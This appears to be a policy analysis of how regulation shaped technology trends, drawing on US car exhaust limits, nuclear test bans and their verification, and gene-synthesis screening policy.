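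Converters also required oil companies to change their gasoline. The companies added lead to make engines run smoothly, but lead coats the metals in a converter and ruins it. From 1974 the EPA required unleaded gasoline for new cars with converters, as *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* recounts. This had a large side benefit, because lead is poisonous. Lead levels in the air of Los Angeles were 50 times higher in the 1970s than today, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog...* (2026).

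Honda met the original 1975 limits without a converter. Its CVCC engine had a small extra chamber in which a fuel-rich mixture ignited easily. The flame then spread to the main cylinder, where a much leaner mixture burned more completely. To answer the objection that this would work only in small cars, Honda rebuilt the engine of a Chevrolet Impala in the same way, and the car also met the limits when the EPA tested it in 1973.

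That made it hard for Detroit's carmakers to argue that the limits were physically impossible to meet, although it didn't prove that factories could rebuild millions of engines by 1975. The three-way converter, which was much better at removing nitrogen oxides, eventually replaced the CVCC engine. If Congress had required a particular device in 1970, it could easily have picked one that later proved inferior.

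The EPA estimated the cost of the new equipment for the 90% reduction at about $746 per car. That was substantial, but far from enough to end car production.

### How much of the fall the limits caused

Jacobsen and colleagues collected official test results for nearly every new car and light truck sold in the United States since 1972, and added an older study of about 1,000 cars. Average carbon monoxide emissions fell from 83 grams per mile in the 1960s to 0.5 in 2020, or about 9% a year. At that rate emissions halve every seven years, though much of the fall came in steps when limits tightened. Emissions per mile had been flat before the limits began, so policy seems to have started a downward trend rather than slowed an existing one.

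Carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from California cars fell in 1966, when the state's limits began, but emissions from cars elsewhere in the country didn't fall until federal limits began in 1968. Manufacturers evidently had the technology in 1966 but left it out of cars that didn't have to meet a limit. Emissions of nitrogen oxides, which neither government yet limited, rose slightly. Using difference-in-differences, Jacobsen and colleagues estimated that making a limit 1% stricter lowered emissions by about 0.8%.

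For 1982 to 2000, the study compared cars with light trucks, whose limits tightened at different times. About 17 million readings from Colorado's vehicle inspections produced a similar estimate, a 0.86% fall in emissions for each 1% tightening. In tests of new vehicles the fall was 0.54%, probably because many of them were already cleaner than the law required. Adjusting for gasoline prices, fuel economy rules and the chemical content of fuel made little difference.

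From these and other estimates, they conclude that the limits caused between half and all of the long-term decline. They measured the changes in logarithms, and half of a hundredfold fall on a logarithmic scale is a tenfold fall. So even on the lowest estimate, the limits alone would have cut emissions per mile by about 90%.

The carbon monoxide limit for cars stayed at 3.4 grams per mile from 1981 to 2016, yet emissions kept falling far below it. One likely reason is that the equipment that removes hydrocarbons also removes carbon monoxide, and the hydrocarbon limits did get stricter. Manufacturers also leave a safety margin because the EPA checks cars again after several years of use. Between 1975 and 2008, emissions recalls covered 80 million vehicles, about 16% of all those sold, although some were for minor reclassifications. Manufacturers may have widened their safety margins as emission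 controls got cheaper.

Exhaust limits probably caused most of the decline. Engineers told Jacobsen and colleagues that the improvements drivers notice don't reduce these pollutants, and few buyers know how much their cars emit. A rough comparison with Europe also supports this explanation. European manufacturers were fitting converters to cars for the American market in the 1970s, but most cars they sold at home lacked them until the European Community effectively required them in 1992 and 1993. Exhaust limits have since become the usual approach in most of the world, including China, India and Brazil.

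These results apply to limits that the industry managed to meet. Jacobsen and colleagues expect that emissions would have responded less to each tightening if Congress had required a 99.5% cut in 1970.

### Patents, airbags and credible deadlines

If the limits forced new technology, research should have increased when they tightened. In *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007) found 2,098 successful US patent applications for car emission controls between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade and stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s. They rose again around 1990, when Congress passed the next major tightening.

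Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011), in *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, measured how strict the rules were by the estimated cost of the equipment that each car needed. Higher costs were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, even after accounting for the total number of automotive patents. In 1978–81 the relationship was weakly negative. This may be because Congress had just postponed the targets, which discouraged research, or because companies had already worked out the main ideas. The paper also reports that the early rules temporarily made American firms more innovative than their foreign rivals.

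This is weaker evidence than Dugoua's study of CFC substitutes because it has no comparison group of similar, unregulated technologies. Equipment cost is also an imperfect measure of strictness, since successful research can lower it. But the timing fits, and it agrees with the emissions evidence.

Airbags show that setting a demanding standard isn't enough. Around 1970 the Department of Transportation told the same manufacturers to protect front-seat passengers automatically by July 1973, which in practice meant airbags. Airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) attributes the slower progress on airbags to politics and the way the agencies carried out the rules, not to differences in cost or complexity. The safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, whereas the EPA could grant only a short suspension of the exhaust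 limits, and only Congress could grant a longer one.

In *Innovation and Technology Policy*, Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) are not fully convinced by Gerard and Lave's explanation. Companies had introduced both technologies by 1975, but the two may not have been equally ready for mass production. Two cases are also too few to separate the effect of the agencies' powers from that of the technologies. Gerard and Lave's explanation does fit the difference in carmakers' investment. According to a summary of their work in *Regulator credibility*, General Motors and Ford invested heavily in emission controls, while Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that the EPA would enforce the law.

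### More driving and older cars

Americans drove about 1.1 trillion miles in 1970 and about 3.3 trillion in 2024, and the number of registered vehicles rose from about 110 million to over 280 million. Exhaust limits don't appear to have slowed either trend. Miles driven grew about 2% a year, much more slowly than emissions per mile fell. If every car on the road were new, a 99% cut in emissions per mile would reduce total pollution by about 97%, even with three times as much driving.

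But most cars aren't new. In Colorado in 2014, vehicles more than ten years old produced 70% to 80% of the pollution from cars and light trucks. Older vehicles had to meet looser limits when they were built, and their converters wear out. The average American vehicle was 6 years old in 1970 and 12 in 2018. That is partly because cars last longer now, but the limits may also have contributed by making new cars more expensive, which encourages people to keep old ones.

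Many states make the problem slightly worse by charging lower annual fees for old vehicles. The owner of an 18-year-old vehicle paid on average $40 less a year than the owner of a 4-year-old one, even though the older vehicle did about $700 more damage through air pollution. Even a very effective limit on new products can therefore take decades to clean up everything in use.

### Where the gains in fuel economy went

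In 1975 Congress also set fuel economy standards, which required manufacturers' new cars to average 18 miles per gallon in 1978 and 27.5 by 1985. Burning less fuel produces less carbon dioxide, but the reductions were much smaller than those from the exhaust limits. Carbon dioxide per mile fell 55% between 1957 and 2017, according to Jacobsen and colleagues. Most of the fall came in the late 1970s and the 2010s, when the standards tightened. Between 1982 and 2007 neither the standards nor the emissions changed much.

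Engineers kept improving engines during those 25 years. The economist Christopher Knittel estimated in 2011 that fuel economy could have risen nearly 60% between 1980 and 2006 if vehicles had kept their 1980 weight and power. Manufacturers instead used much of the progress to make vehicles heavier and faster, which buyers wanted. Many buyers also switched from cars to light trucks, a category that included sport utility vehicles and had looser standards.

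Manufacturers can't use a better catalytic converter to add horsepower, as they can with a more efficient engine. Jacobsen and colleagues found that exhaust limits had no effect on horsepower or other basic features of vehicles, so buyers gave up little except money. No commercially practical device removes carbon dioxide from a car's exhaust, so to reduce those emissions manufacturers have to make cars that burn less fuel or change the source of power, which affects the whole vehicle.

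### Volkswagen and the test

Exhaust limits apply to emissions measured in a standard test. In 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had installed software that made diesel cars run cleanly only during the test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Independent researchers had exposed the gap by measuring the exhaust of cars as they drove. Volkswagen paid $22 billion in what Jacobsen and colleagues describe as the largest car settlement in American history.

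The decline was almost certainly real for American gasoline cars, even though the 99% figure comes mainly from official tests, which the scandal called into question. Emissions in Colorado's inspections of used cars fell by roughly 90% between the 1982 and 2010 models, about as much as in the tests of new ones. Roadside sensors, which a car's software can't recognize as a test, also detected a decline, though they are too imprecise to measure its exact size.

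Exhaust limits worked less well for diesel cars in Europe, where diesels made up about half of new car sales for years, compared with a tiny share in the United States. The European limit on their nitrogen oxide emissions fell by about 85% between 2000 and 2014, but emissions on the road fell only about 40%, according to the International Council on Clean Transportation, the group that commissioned the American tests of Volkswagen's cars. Until the European Union began requiring tests on real roads in 2017, its limits had reduced emissions much more in tests than in actual driving.

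### The rollbacks of 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the US government has reversed many of its rules on greenhouse gases and fuel economy. In July 2025 Congress reduced the fines for missing fuel economy standards to zero. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, together with all federal greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. The repeal left the limits on carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides in place.

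In June 2025 President Trump also signed resolutions of Congress that revoked three of California's waivers. One had allowed California to require that all new cars sold in the state be zero-emission vehicles or plug-in hybrids by 2035. California and other states sued. The resolutions did not repeal the part of the Clean Air Act that allows California to request waivers.

Some limits on the older pollutants have also been affected. One of the revoked waivers covered stricter limits on nitrogen oxides from heavy trucks, and the 2035 rule also included tighter exhaust limits for gasoline cars. In March 2025 the EPA said it would reconsider a 2024 rule that tightened the federal limits on these pollutants starting with the 2027 model year.

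## What did nuclear test bans stop, and what continued?

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed to the first nuclear test ban, which ended their tests in the atmosphere. Radioactive fallout dropped sharply, but the three countries then carried out more than twice as many tests underground as they had above ground. Exhaust limits had a similar result, making cars cleaner without reducing driving.

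Nuclear testing nearly ended in the 1990s. By then the Cold War was over, and the countries that had tested most had the least to gain from further tests. Only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon this century, although the United States now threatens to resume testing and accuses China and Russia of secret tests.

### Tests per year since 1945

The standard dataset comes from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armaments. Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* counts 2,058 explosions, including the two American attacks on Japan. No country has announced a test since 2017. The table groups the explosions by period, and the atmospheric category includes a few underwater tests.

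| Years | Main event | Atmospheric | Underground | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–50 | First weapons | 9 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1951–58 | Early arms race | 269 | 22 | 36 |
| 1959–60 | Three-power moratorium | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1961–62 | Testing resumes | 176 | 73 | 125 |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| 1964–74 | Tests move underground | 61 | 620 | 62 |
| 1975–84 | 150-kiloton limit | 8 | 530 | 54 |
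| 1985–90 | Cold War winds down | 0 | 192 | 32 |
| 1991–96 | National moratoria | 0 | 35 | 6 |
| 1997–2026 | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 0 | 10 | 0.3 |

The number of nuclear tests per year rose from 16 in 1954 to 55 in 1957, doubling about every 20 months. This exponential trend was in an input to weapons research, not in the weapons themselves. A test ban limits experiments, whereas the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 directly limited the size of warships.

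### The pause of 1958 to 1961

The three powers stopped testing in November 1958 and resumed in September 1961, according to the notes to an earlier SIPRI table, *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*. France had not joined the moratorium and exploded its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union carried out 58 atmospheric tests between resuming and the end of 1961, about one every two days. The world total of 178 tests in 1962 is still the record.

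The pause had little lasting effect on the number of tests. From 1959 to 1962 there were an average of 63 tests a year, slightly more than in 1957, even though two of those years had almost none. This looks like an overhang, since designers could keep working during the pause and then test several years of ideas at once. But the Berlin crisis of 1961 also gave both sides political reasons to test.

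The Soviet Union later stopped testing unilaterally, from August 1985 to February 1987, while the United States continued. The Soviet Union conducted 27 tests in 1984, 23 in 1987 and 16 in 1988. It didn't make up the missed tests afterward, so a pause doesn't inevitably lead to a rush like the one in 1961 and 1962.

### The 1963 treaty and fallout

India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a ban on all nuclear tests in 1954. Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, attributes the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty to protests against the effects of testing on health and the environment. The Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for test bans, writes in *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* that President Kennedy wanted a complete ban, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. Inspections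 mattered because a small underground explosion could pass for an earthquake. Other countries can detect radioactive debris from an atmospheric explosion from far away, so the negotiators banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, and left underground tests legal.

The effect on fallout was large. Nuclear explosions produce strontium-90, which people and animals absorb because it behaves chemically like calcium. Most of it went into the stratosphere, where it tended to stay until the following spring. *Worldwide Deposition of Strontium-90 through 1990* (Monetti, 1996) shows a small peak in the amount reaching the ground in 1959, a year after the 1958 tests, and the highest peak in 1963, a year after the record number of tests. Annual deposition then fell sharply. By 1983 it was only 0.5 petabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity), the lowest figure since measurements began, according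 to the Environmental Measurements Laboratory's *Worldwide deposition of 90Sr through 1983*.

As with CFCs, stopping the source didn't remove what had already accumulated. Strontium-90 takes about 28 years to lose half its radioactivity. The total amount on the ground peaked at 451 PBq in 1966, stayed near that level for six years, and was still 311 PBq at the end of 1990.

Carbon-14 shows the same turning point. In the northern hemisphere, its level in the air nearly doubled before peaking in 1963–64. *Atmospheric Radiocarbon for the Period 1950–2019* (Hua, Turnbull and colleagues, 2021) reports a roughly exponential fall since then. The level fell because plants and oceans absorbed carbon-14 while nobody was adding much more. Radioactive decay contributed almost nothing, since carbon-14 has a half-life of more than 5,000 years.

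France and China refused to sign the treaty, so their testing can be compared with that of its members, a comparison that isn't possible for the Montreal Protocol. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 455 atmospheric tests by the three original members before the treaty and none after it. After the treaty, France conducted 46 more atmospheric tests, the last in 1974, and China conducted 23, the last in 1980.

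The comparison probably exaggerates the treaty's effect somewhat. The United States had already tested underground 89 times by the end of 1962, so it could give up atmospheric tests fairly easily. The superpowers had also just finished an exceptionally large series of tests and would probably have tested less for a while anyway. But neither factor explains why they never resumed atmospheric testing, so the treaty very likely caused most of the change.

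### The 150-kiloton limit

The Soviet Union tested underground twice before the 1963 treaty and 494 times afterward. About 70% of all nuclear explosions on record took place after 1963, and most of the tests were for developing weapons or studying their effects. Some underground tests leaked radioactive material into the air.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Both sides could keep testing, and the yearly count hardly changed, with 55 tests in 1974, 54 in 1977 and 66 in 1978. President Carter tried again to negotiate a complete ban, but the talks failed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

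The 1974 treaty was still stuck in the US Senate in the 1980s because of arguments over Soviet cheating, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts. Part of the problem was technical. Seismologists estimate an explosion's energy, or yield, from the size of the waves it sends through the ground. For the main Soviet test site they use approximately

m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

where m is the seismic magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. A 150-kiloton test there has a magnitude of about 6.1. But the first number in the formula depends on the local rock, and some rock weakens the waves much more than others. If an observer gets that number wrong by 0.3, a legal 150-kiloton test looks like one of about 380 kilotons.

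The two governments dealt with this by letting American and Soviet scientists measure the yields of explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990, when testing was already declining.

### How testing ended

The number of nuclear tests worldwide fell from 57 in 1984 to 18 in 1990, before any lasting moratorium. The Soviet Union tested once in 1990 and never again. It had carried out nearly two-thirds of its tests in Kazakhstan, where a protest movement pressed Moscow to close the Semipalatinsk test site. In October 1991 the Soviet government announced a one-year moratorium on testing.

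American campaigners used this to persuade Congress to pass a moratorium in 1992. President George H. W. Bush objected strongly but signed it as part of a larger spending bill. The last American test took place that September, and another, code-named Icecap, was nearly ready when the law stopped it. President Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993 and backed a complete ban.

Countries without nuclear weapons also had some leverage, because in 1995 they had to decide whether to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which they promise not to acquire such weapons. They wanted a test ban in return, and the conference that extended the treaty also set a 1996 deadline for finishing one. When India blocked agreement in the negotiating forum, supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which approved it 158 to 3. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature on September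 24, 1996.

The end of the Cold War explains much of the decline, since the superpowers had stopped testing years before there was a treaty to sign. France and China are better evidence that the treaty mattered. Both said they needed final tests before accepting a ban. France broke its moratorium to conduct six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, and China held its last test on July 29, 1996, eight weeks before signing. Both have observed moratoria since.

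India, Pakistan and North Korea refused to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and all three later tested nuclear weapons. This could mean that the treaty restrained its members, or that only countries already willing to stop testing joined it. India and Pakistan each stopped after a few days of tests in May 1998, though neither signed the treaty. They may have been responding to sanctions and to the general disapproval of testing that the treaty encouraged.

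The treaty has never entered into force because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, list six that have signed but not ratified (China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States) and three that have not signed (India, Pakistan and North Korea). The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

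### What the monitoring network can detect

The treaty organization has built most of its monitoring network anyway. It reports that 307 of the 337 planned facilities are working (CTBTO, 2026). They record ground vibrations, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The network detected all six North Korean tests.

Seismologists identified North Korea's 2017 nuclear test from its depth of less than a kilometer, its location within a few hundred meters of earlier tests, and seismic waves that resembled those from an explosion. Published magnitudes ranged from 5.7 to 6.3, which correspond to yields of 46 to 290 kilotons under the formula for the Soviet test site. The US government estimated 140 kilotons.

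Seismic waves can't show that an explosion was nuclear, so scientists also look for radioactive xenon gas leaking from the ground. They found it after the 2006 and 2013 tests but not after those in 2009 and 2016, and the 2017 results were ambiguous.

The network can identify explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more. That is 2% to 3% of the yield of the bombs used on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to the organization's head, Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*. A country could try to hide a larger test by setting it off in a big underground cavity, which weakens the seismic waves. The largest recorded reduction in apparent yield was a factor of 70, in salt, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. In rock, the factor would be 20 to 40.

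Experts disagree about how serious this loophole is. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, argues that the network cannot detect weapon-sized explosions hidden this way. A 2012 study by the US National Academies concluded that hidden tests of several kilotons would probably be detectable, but that conclusion relied on national intelligence agencies' sensors as well as the network. Kitov adds that software for matching new signals to old ones has improved since 2020 and can now find small events that routine processing missed.

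### Why stopping was cheap for the leading powers

By 1996 the United States had carried out 1,030 tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China 45. A ban therefore preserved a large American lead in test data. When President Trump threatened in 2025 to resume testing, specialists quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) warned that other countries would also resume testing and could catch up.

The United States also found a substitute for testing. Its Stockpile Stewardship Program maintains existing warheads using old test data, computer simulations and laboratory experiments. In subcritical experiments, for example, scientists shock plutonium with chemical explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Doubts about whether the program could keep warheads reliable were one reason the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999. The Arms Control Association reports that the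 program has since worked better than anyone expected, and the weapons laboratories regularly confirm that they do not need to test.

As with CFCs, the substitute, simulation, wasn't ready when the restriction began. The government had much more reason to invest in it once it could no longer test. But Barrett's point about treaties applies too, because the United States and Russia agreed to give up something that was losing its value to them.

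### Did the bans slow weapon design?

By one measure of capability, the size of the largest explosion, nuclear weapons stopped advancing in October 1961. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons that month, and nobody has exploded a larger one. The military had good reasons to lose interest in larger bombs even without the 1963 treaty, which allowed tests only underground, where nobody could contain such an explosion.

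Very large bombs would probably have disappeared even without a treaty. The radius within which a blast destroys buildings grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so the destroyed area grows with the yield to the power 2/3. An eight-megaton bomb therefore destroys about four times the area of a one-megaton bomb, half as much as eight separate one-megaton bombs. As missiles became more accurate, a smaller warhead was also enough to destroy a given target.

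The 1963 treaty did little to slow work on making warheads smaller and lighter for their yield, because underground testing allowed that work to continue for three decades. The later 150-kiloton limit prevented full-power tests of larger weapons, but many existing and planned warheads were below or close to the limit.

The 1996 treaty more plausibly slowed weapons development. According to the National Academies study, countries with long testing experience are unlikely to deploy new types of strategic weapon beyond the range of their past tests without first conducting several multi-kiloton tests. Countries new to nuclear weapons face a larger obstacle. South Africa built six simple bombs without any confirmed test, but a hydrogen bomb light enough for a long-range missile is much harder to trust without testing. North Korea ignored the ban and went from its first test to a plausible hydrogen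 bomb in 11 years and six tests.

It is hard to say how much design work the treaty prevented. Every country has been under pressure not to test since 1996, so there is no country to compare against, and the major powers wanted few new types of warhead after the Cold War. Still, French and Chinese leaders accepted international criticism to finish their last tests, which suggests they expected the ban to limit their weapons development. The treaty has probably held back new designs, though mostly when demand for them was low.

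### Warhead numbers

Test bans did not limit how many weapons a country could build, and stockpiles kept growing for more than 20 years after the 1963 treaty. In 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union had nearly 65,000 warheads between them, according to Al Jazeera's *Infographic*. By 2022 the United States and Russia had about 11,400, a fall of more than 80%, or an average of nearly 5% a year.

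Separate arms-reduction agreements and the end of the Cold War caused this decline. The last of those agreements, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. It expired in February 2026, and no treaty now limits either arsenal.

China has about 600 warheads and is building more. Asia Times (2026) points out that China has little reason to accept a limit on warheads while it has only about a tenth as many as either rival. Tests were different, since China stopped testing in 1996, when it was even further behind.

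### Threats to resume testing

On October 30, 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered officials to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. The energy secretary suggested that this meant experiments without a nuclear explosion, but the White House did not confirm it. *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026) reports that an internal planning document from February 2026 sets a goal of carrying out the order by the end of 2028. The NNSA, which manages American warheads, has said that it sees no technical need for explosive tests.

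American officials justify the threat to resume testing by accusing Russia and China of testing secretly. They have claimed since 2019 that Russia conducts very small tests. In February 2026 they also accused China of conducting a secret test on June 22, 2020, near its old test site at Lop Nur, and of preparing larger tests, with yields in the hundreds of tons. Russia and China deny the accusations, and China calls them a pretext for American testing.

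The public evidence about the 2020 event is inconclusive. The international network recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. The organization's coordinates for them are well over 100 kilometers from the test site, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation, because it found that the signal was consistent with an explosion but that an earthquake could look the same from a single good station.

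American officials put the magnitude at 2.75 and the yield at about 10 tons. If 10 tons is only the apparent yield, and China muffled the explosion in a cavity in rock, the real yield could have been 200 to 400 tons. The difference matters because, according to the National Academies study, tests below 100 tons are useful mainly for safety checks and simple low-yield devices, while tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve a warhead's design.

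Some of the dispute may come from different readings of the treaty. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis told Michigan Public (2026) that the text doesn't define "explosion", so China and Russia may believe it permits very small chain reactions. The Arms Control Association says all the main negotiators understood the treaty to ban any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small.

On-site inspections could help settle such questions, but the treaty allows them only after it enters into force. Until then, countries could agree to something like the 1988 experiments. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) proposes that visitors measure the radiation from debris left in the steel vessel after a small test, which would help show whether a chain reaction had sustained itself. In 2026 China suggested reciprocal visits to nuclear facilities and discussed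 the idea with the United States, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). But an American official told Newsday that China had earlier refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site.

On November 19, 2026, the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement included no steps to limit arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But President Xi Jinping omitted China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate.

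## Has gene-synthesis screening changed the trend or only access?

Laboratories can order custom-made DNA online. Most of the large companies that sell it check each order so that they don't supply the genes of a dangerous virus to the wrong person. This screening affects who can get certain DNA. It wasn't designed to change the price of DNA or how much of it companies make, and it has probably had little effect on either.

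It is much harder to tell whether screening has prevented any harm. A nuclear test shakes the ground and illegal CFC production shows up in the air, but a person who gives up on buying a virus leaves no trace.

### What the companies sell and what it costs

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, and the order of the bases is its sequence. A customer uploads a sequence to a gene-synthesis company, which builds the molecule and ships it. Laboratories routinely use short single strands, called oligos, in tests. Longer double strands can carry a whole gene, which researchers might put into cells to develop a drug or vaccine. Rob Carlson's *On DNA and Transistors* quotes 2014 world sales of $241 million for oligos and $137 million for genes. One company, GenScript, had about a quarter of the gene market.

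The price of synthetic DNA fell from $4 per base in 2003 to $0.04 in 2015, according to World Science Scholars' *The Synthetic Biology Revolution*. That is a fall of about 32% a year, which halves the price every 22 months. Gene prices have not kept falling at that rate. In August 2026, four companies advertised genes for $0.07 to $0.15 per base pair (a base together with its partner on the other strand), according to BioBricks' *The research synthesis price index* (2026). A fifth company, Elegen, cut its lowest price to $0.07 in January 2026.

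The 2015 figure is lower than any of these, so it probably refers to a cheaper product, such as oligos. Prices from a single company are easier to compare. GenScript reported an average of $0.34 per base pair for genes in 2014 and advertised $0.15 in 2026, a fall of about 7% a year. But Carlson thought the 2014 figure was much too high and that $0.17 was more reasonable, in which case the price has hardly changed in twelve years.

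### How companies screen orders

Gene-synthesis companies use software to compare ordered sequences with a database of genes from regulated pathogens and toxins, and an expert reviews any worrying match. The companies also confirm the customer's identity and check government lists of banned buyers. A customer who wants DNA from a regulated pathogen has to show a legitimate use for it, so a vaccine laboratory can still buy what it needs. Companies in the main industry consortium keep their screening records for eight years, which could help investigators trace an order.

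### Why companies started screening voluntarily

In 2002 scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from a live virus. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, described the work as a warning about terrorism. According to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the gene-synthesis company Blue Heron was already screening orders and had agreed to test new screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001.

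Companies knew that a disaster traced to mail-order DNA could ruin their market, and they also worried about the law. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesize smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably included the one used in smallpox vaccine, and companies feared that they could become accomplices by filling an ordinary order. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a small piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. That summer seven companies formed a consortium, partly to lobby for sensible regulation before anything went wrong.

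Competition nearly weakened these voluntary standards in 2009. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automated check that was faster and cheaper than expert review but less thorough. Critics objected, and the two companies withdrew the plan within months. That November they joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose rules require an expert to review suspicious matches.

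Screening was also a minor expense when DNA was expensive. At a hypothetical $5 per order, it would have added about 0.1% to the $4,000 price of a 1,000-base-pair gene in 2003, but it would add 7% to today's price of $70. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* points out that as synthesis gets cheaper, companies that screen find it harder to compete with those that don't.

This helps explain why parts of the industry now want a law. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, the head of a DNA company, asks Congress for "a level playing field." Companies that had to give up CFCs had a similar reason to want their competitors bound by the same rules.

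### US policy from 2010 to 2026

The US government first issued guidance on screening in 2010. It was voluntary and applied only to companies selling double-stranded DNA. A 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research center, found that most companies were following it. New guidance in 2023 also covered RNA, single-stranded DNA, resellers and the makers of synthesis machines, but was still voluntary.

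The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), introduced the first real requirement. Laboratories that received federal money for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened. The government had no system for checking compliance, so it would rely on suppliers to declare that they complied.

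This rule was due to take effect on April 26, 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days and gave them until November to produce a plan for covering privately funded buyers. They missed both deadlines. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) could not determine whether the rule had a replacement. Epstein and colleagues found that some researchers didn't know whether the 2023 guidance still applied.

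The White House issued a new DNA screening policy on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. According to an analysis by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, federally funded life scientists will have to buy DNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). Suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

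The gene-synthesis screening requirement is still a condition of funding, not a law, so a later president could change it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated in mid-November, notes that no single federal law governs biosecurity.

### Proposed laws in the United States and abroad

In January 2026, U.S. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741). It would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to American customers to screen, regardless of who funds the buyer. The Commerce Department would write the rules and audit the companies, and courts could order violators to pay up to $750,000. Many leading American companies already meet the bill's standards, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026).

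In GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published in June, scientists, security experts and technologists called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of companies that make DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). By mid-November, Congress had not passed S. 3741 or a related House bill, H.R. 10197. NTI hopes for a combined bill early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

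Other governments have not gone much further. The table draws partly on *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026).

| Place | Measure | Who would have to screen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy, November 2026 | Suppliers of federally funded life scientists | Phased in by October 2027 |
| United States | S. 3741, January 2026 | All suppliers of US customers | Not passed |
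| United Kingdom | Guidance, October 2024 | Nobody (voluntary) | Published |
| European Union | Biotech Act, December 2025 | All suppliers in the EU | Proposed, adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers | Stalled over rules on genetically modified organisms |

The European proposal has the largest penalties, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. If it passes, it could be the first law to require screening across a major market.

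### How much of the market takes part

By the usual estimate, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have about 80% of the world market. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, infers that about one in five orders probably goes unscreened. This figure is rough because some companies outside the consortium also screen, and a share of sales isn't the same as a share of orders. Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. The consortium's members include the large Chinese suppliers BGI and Tsingke.

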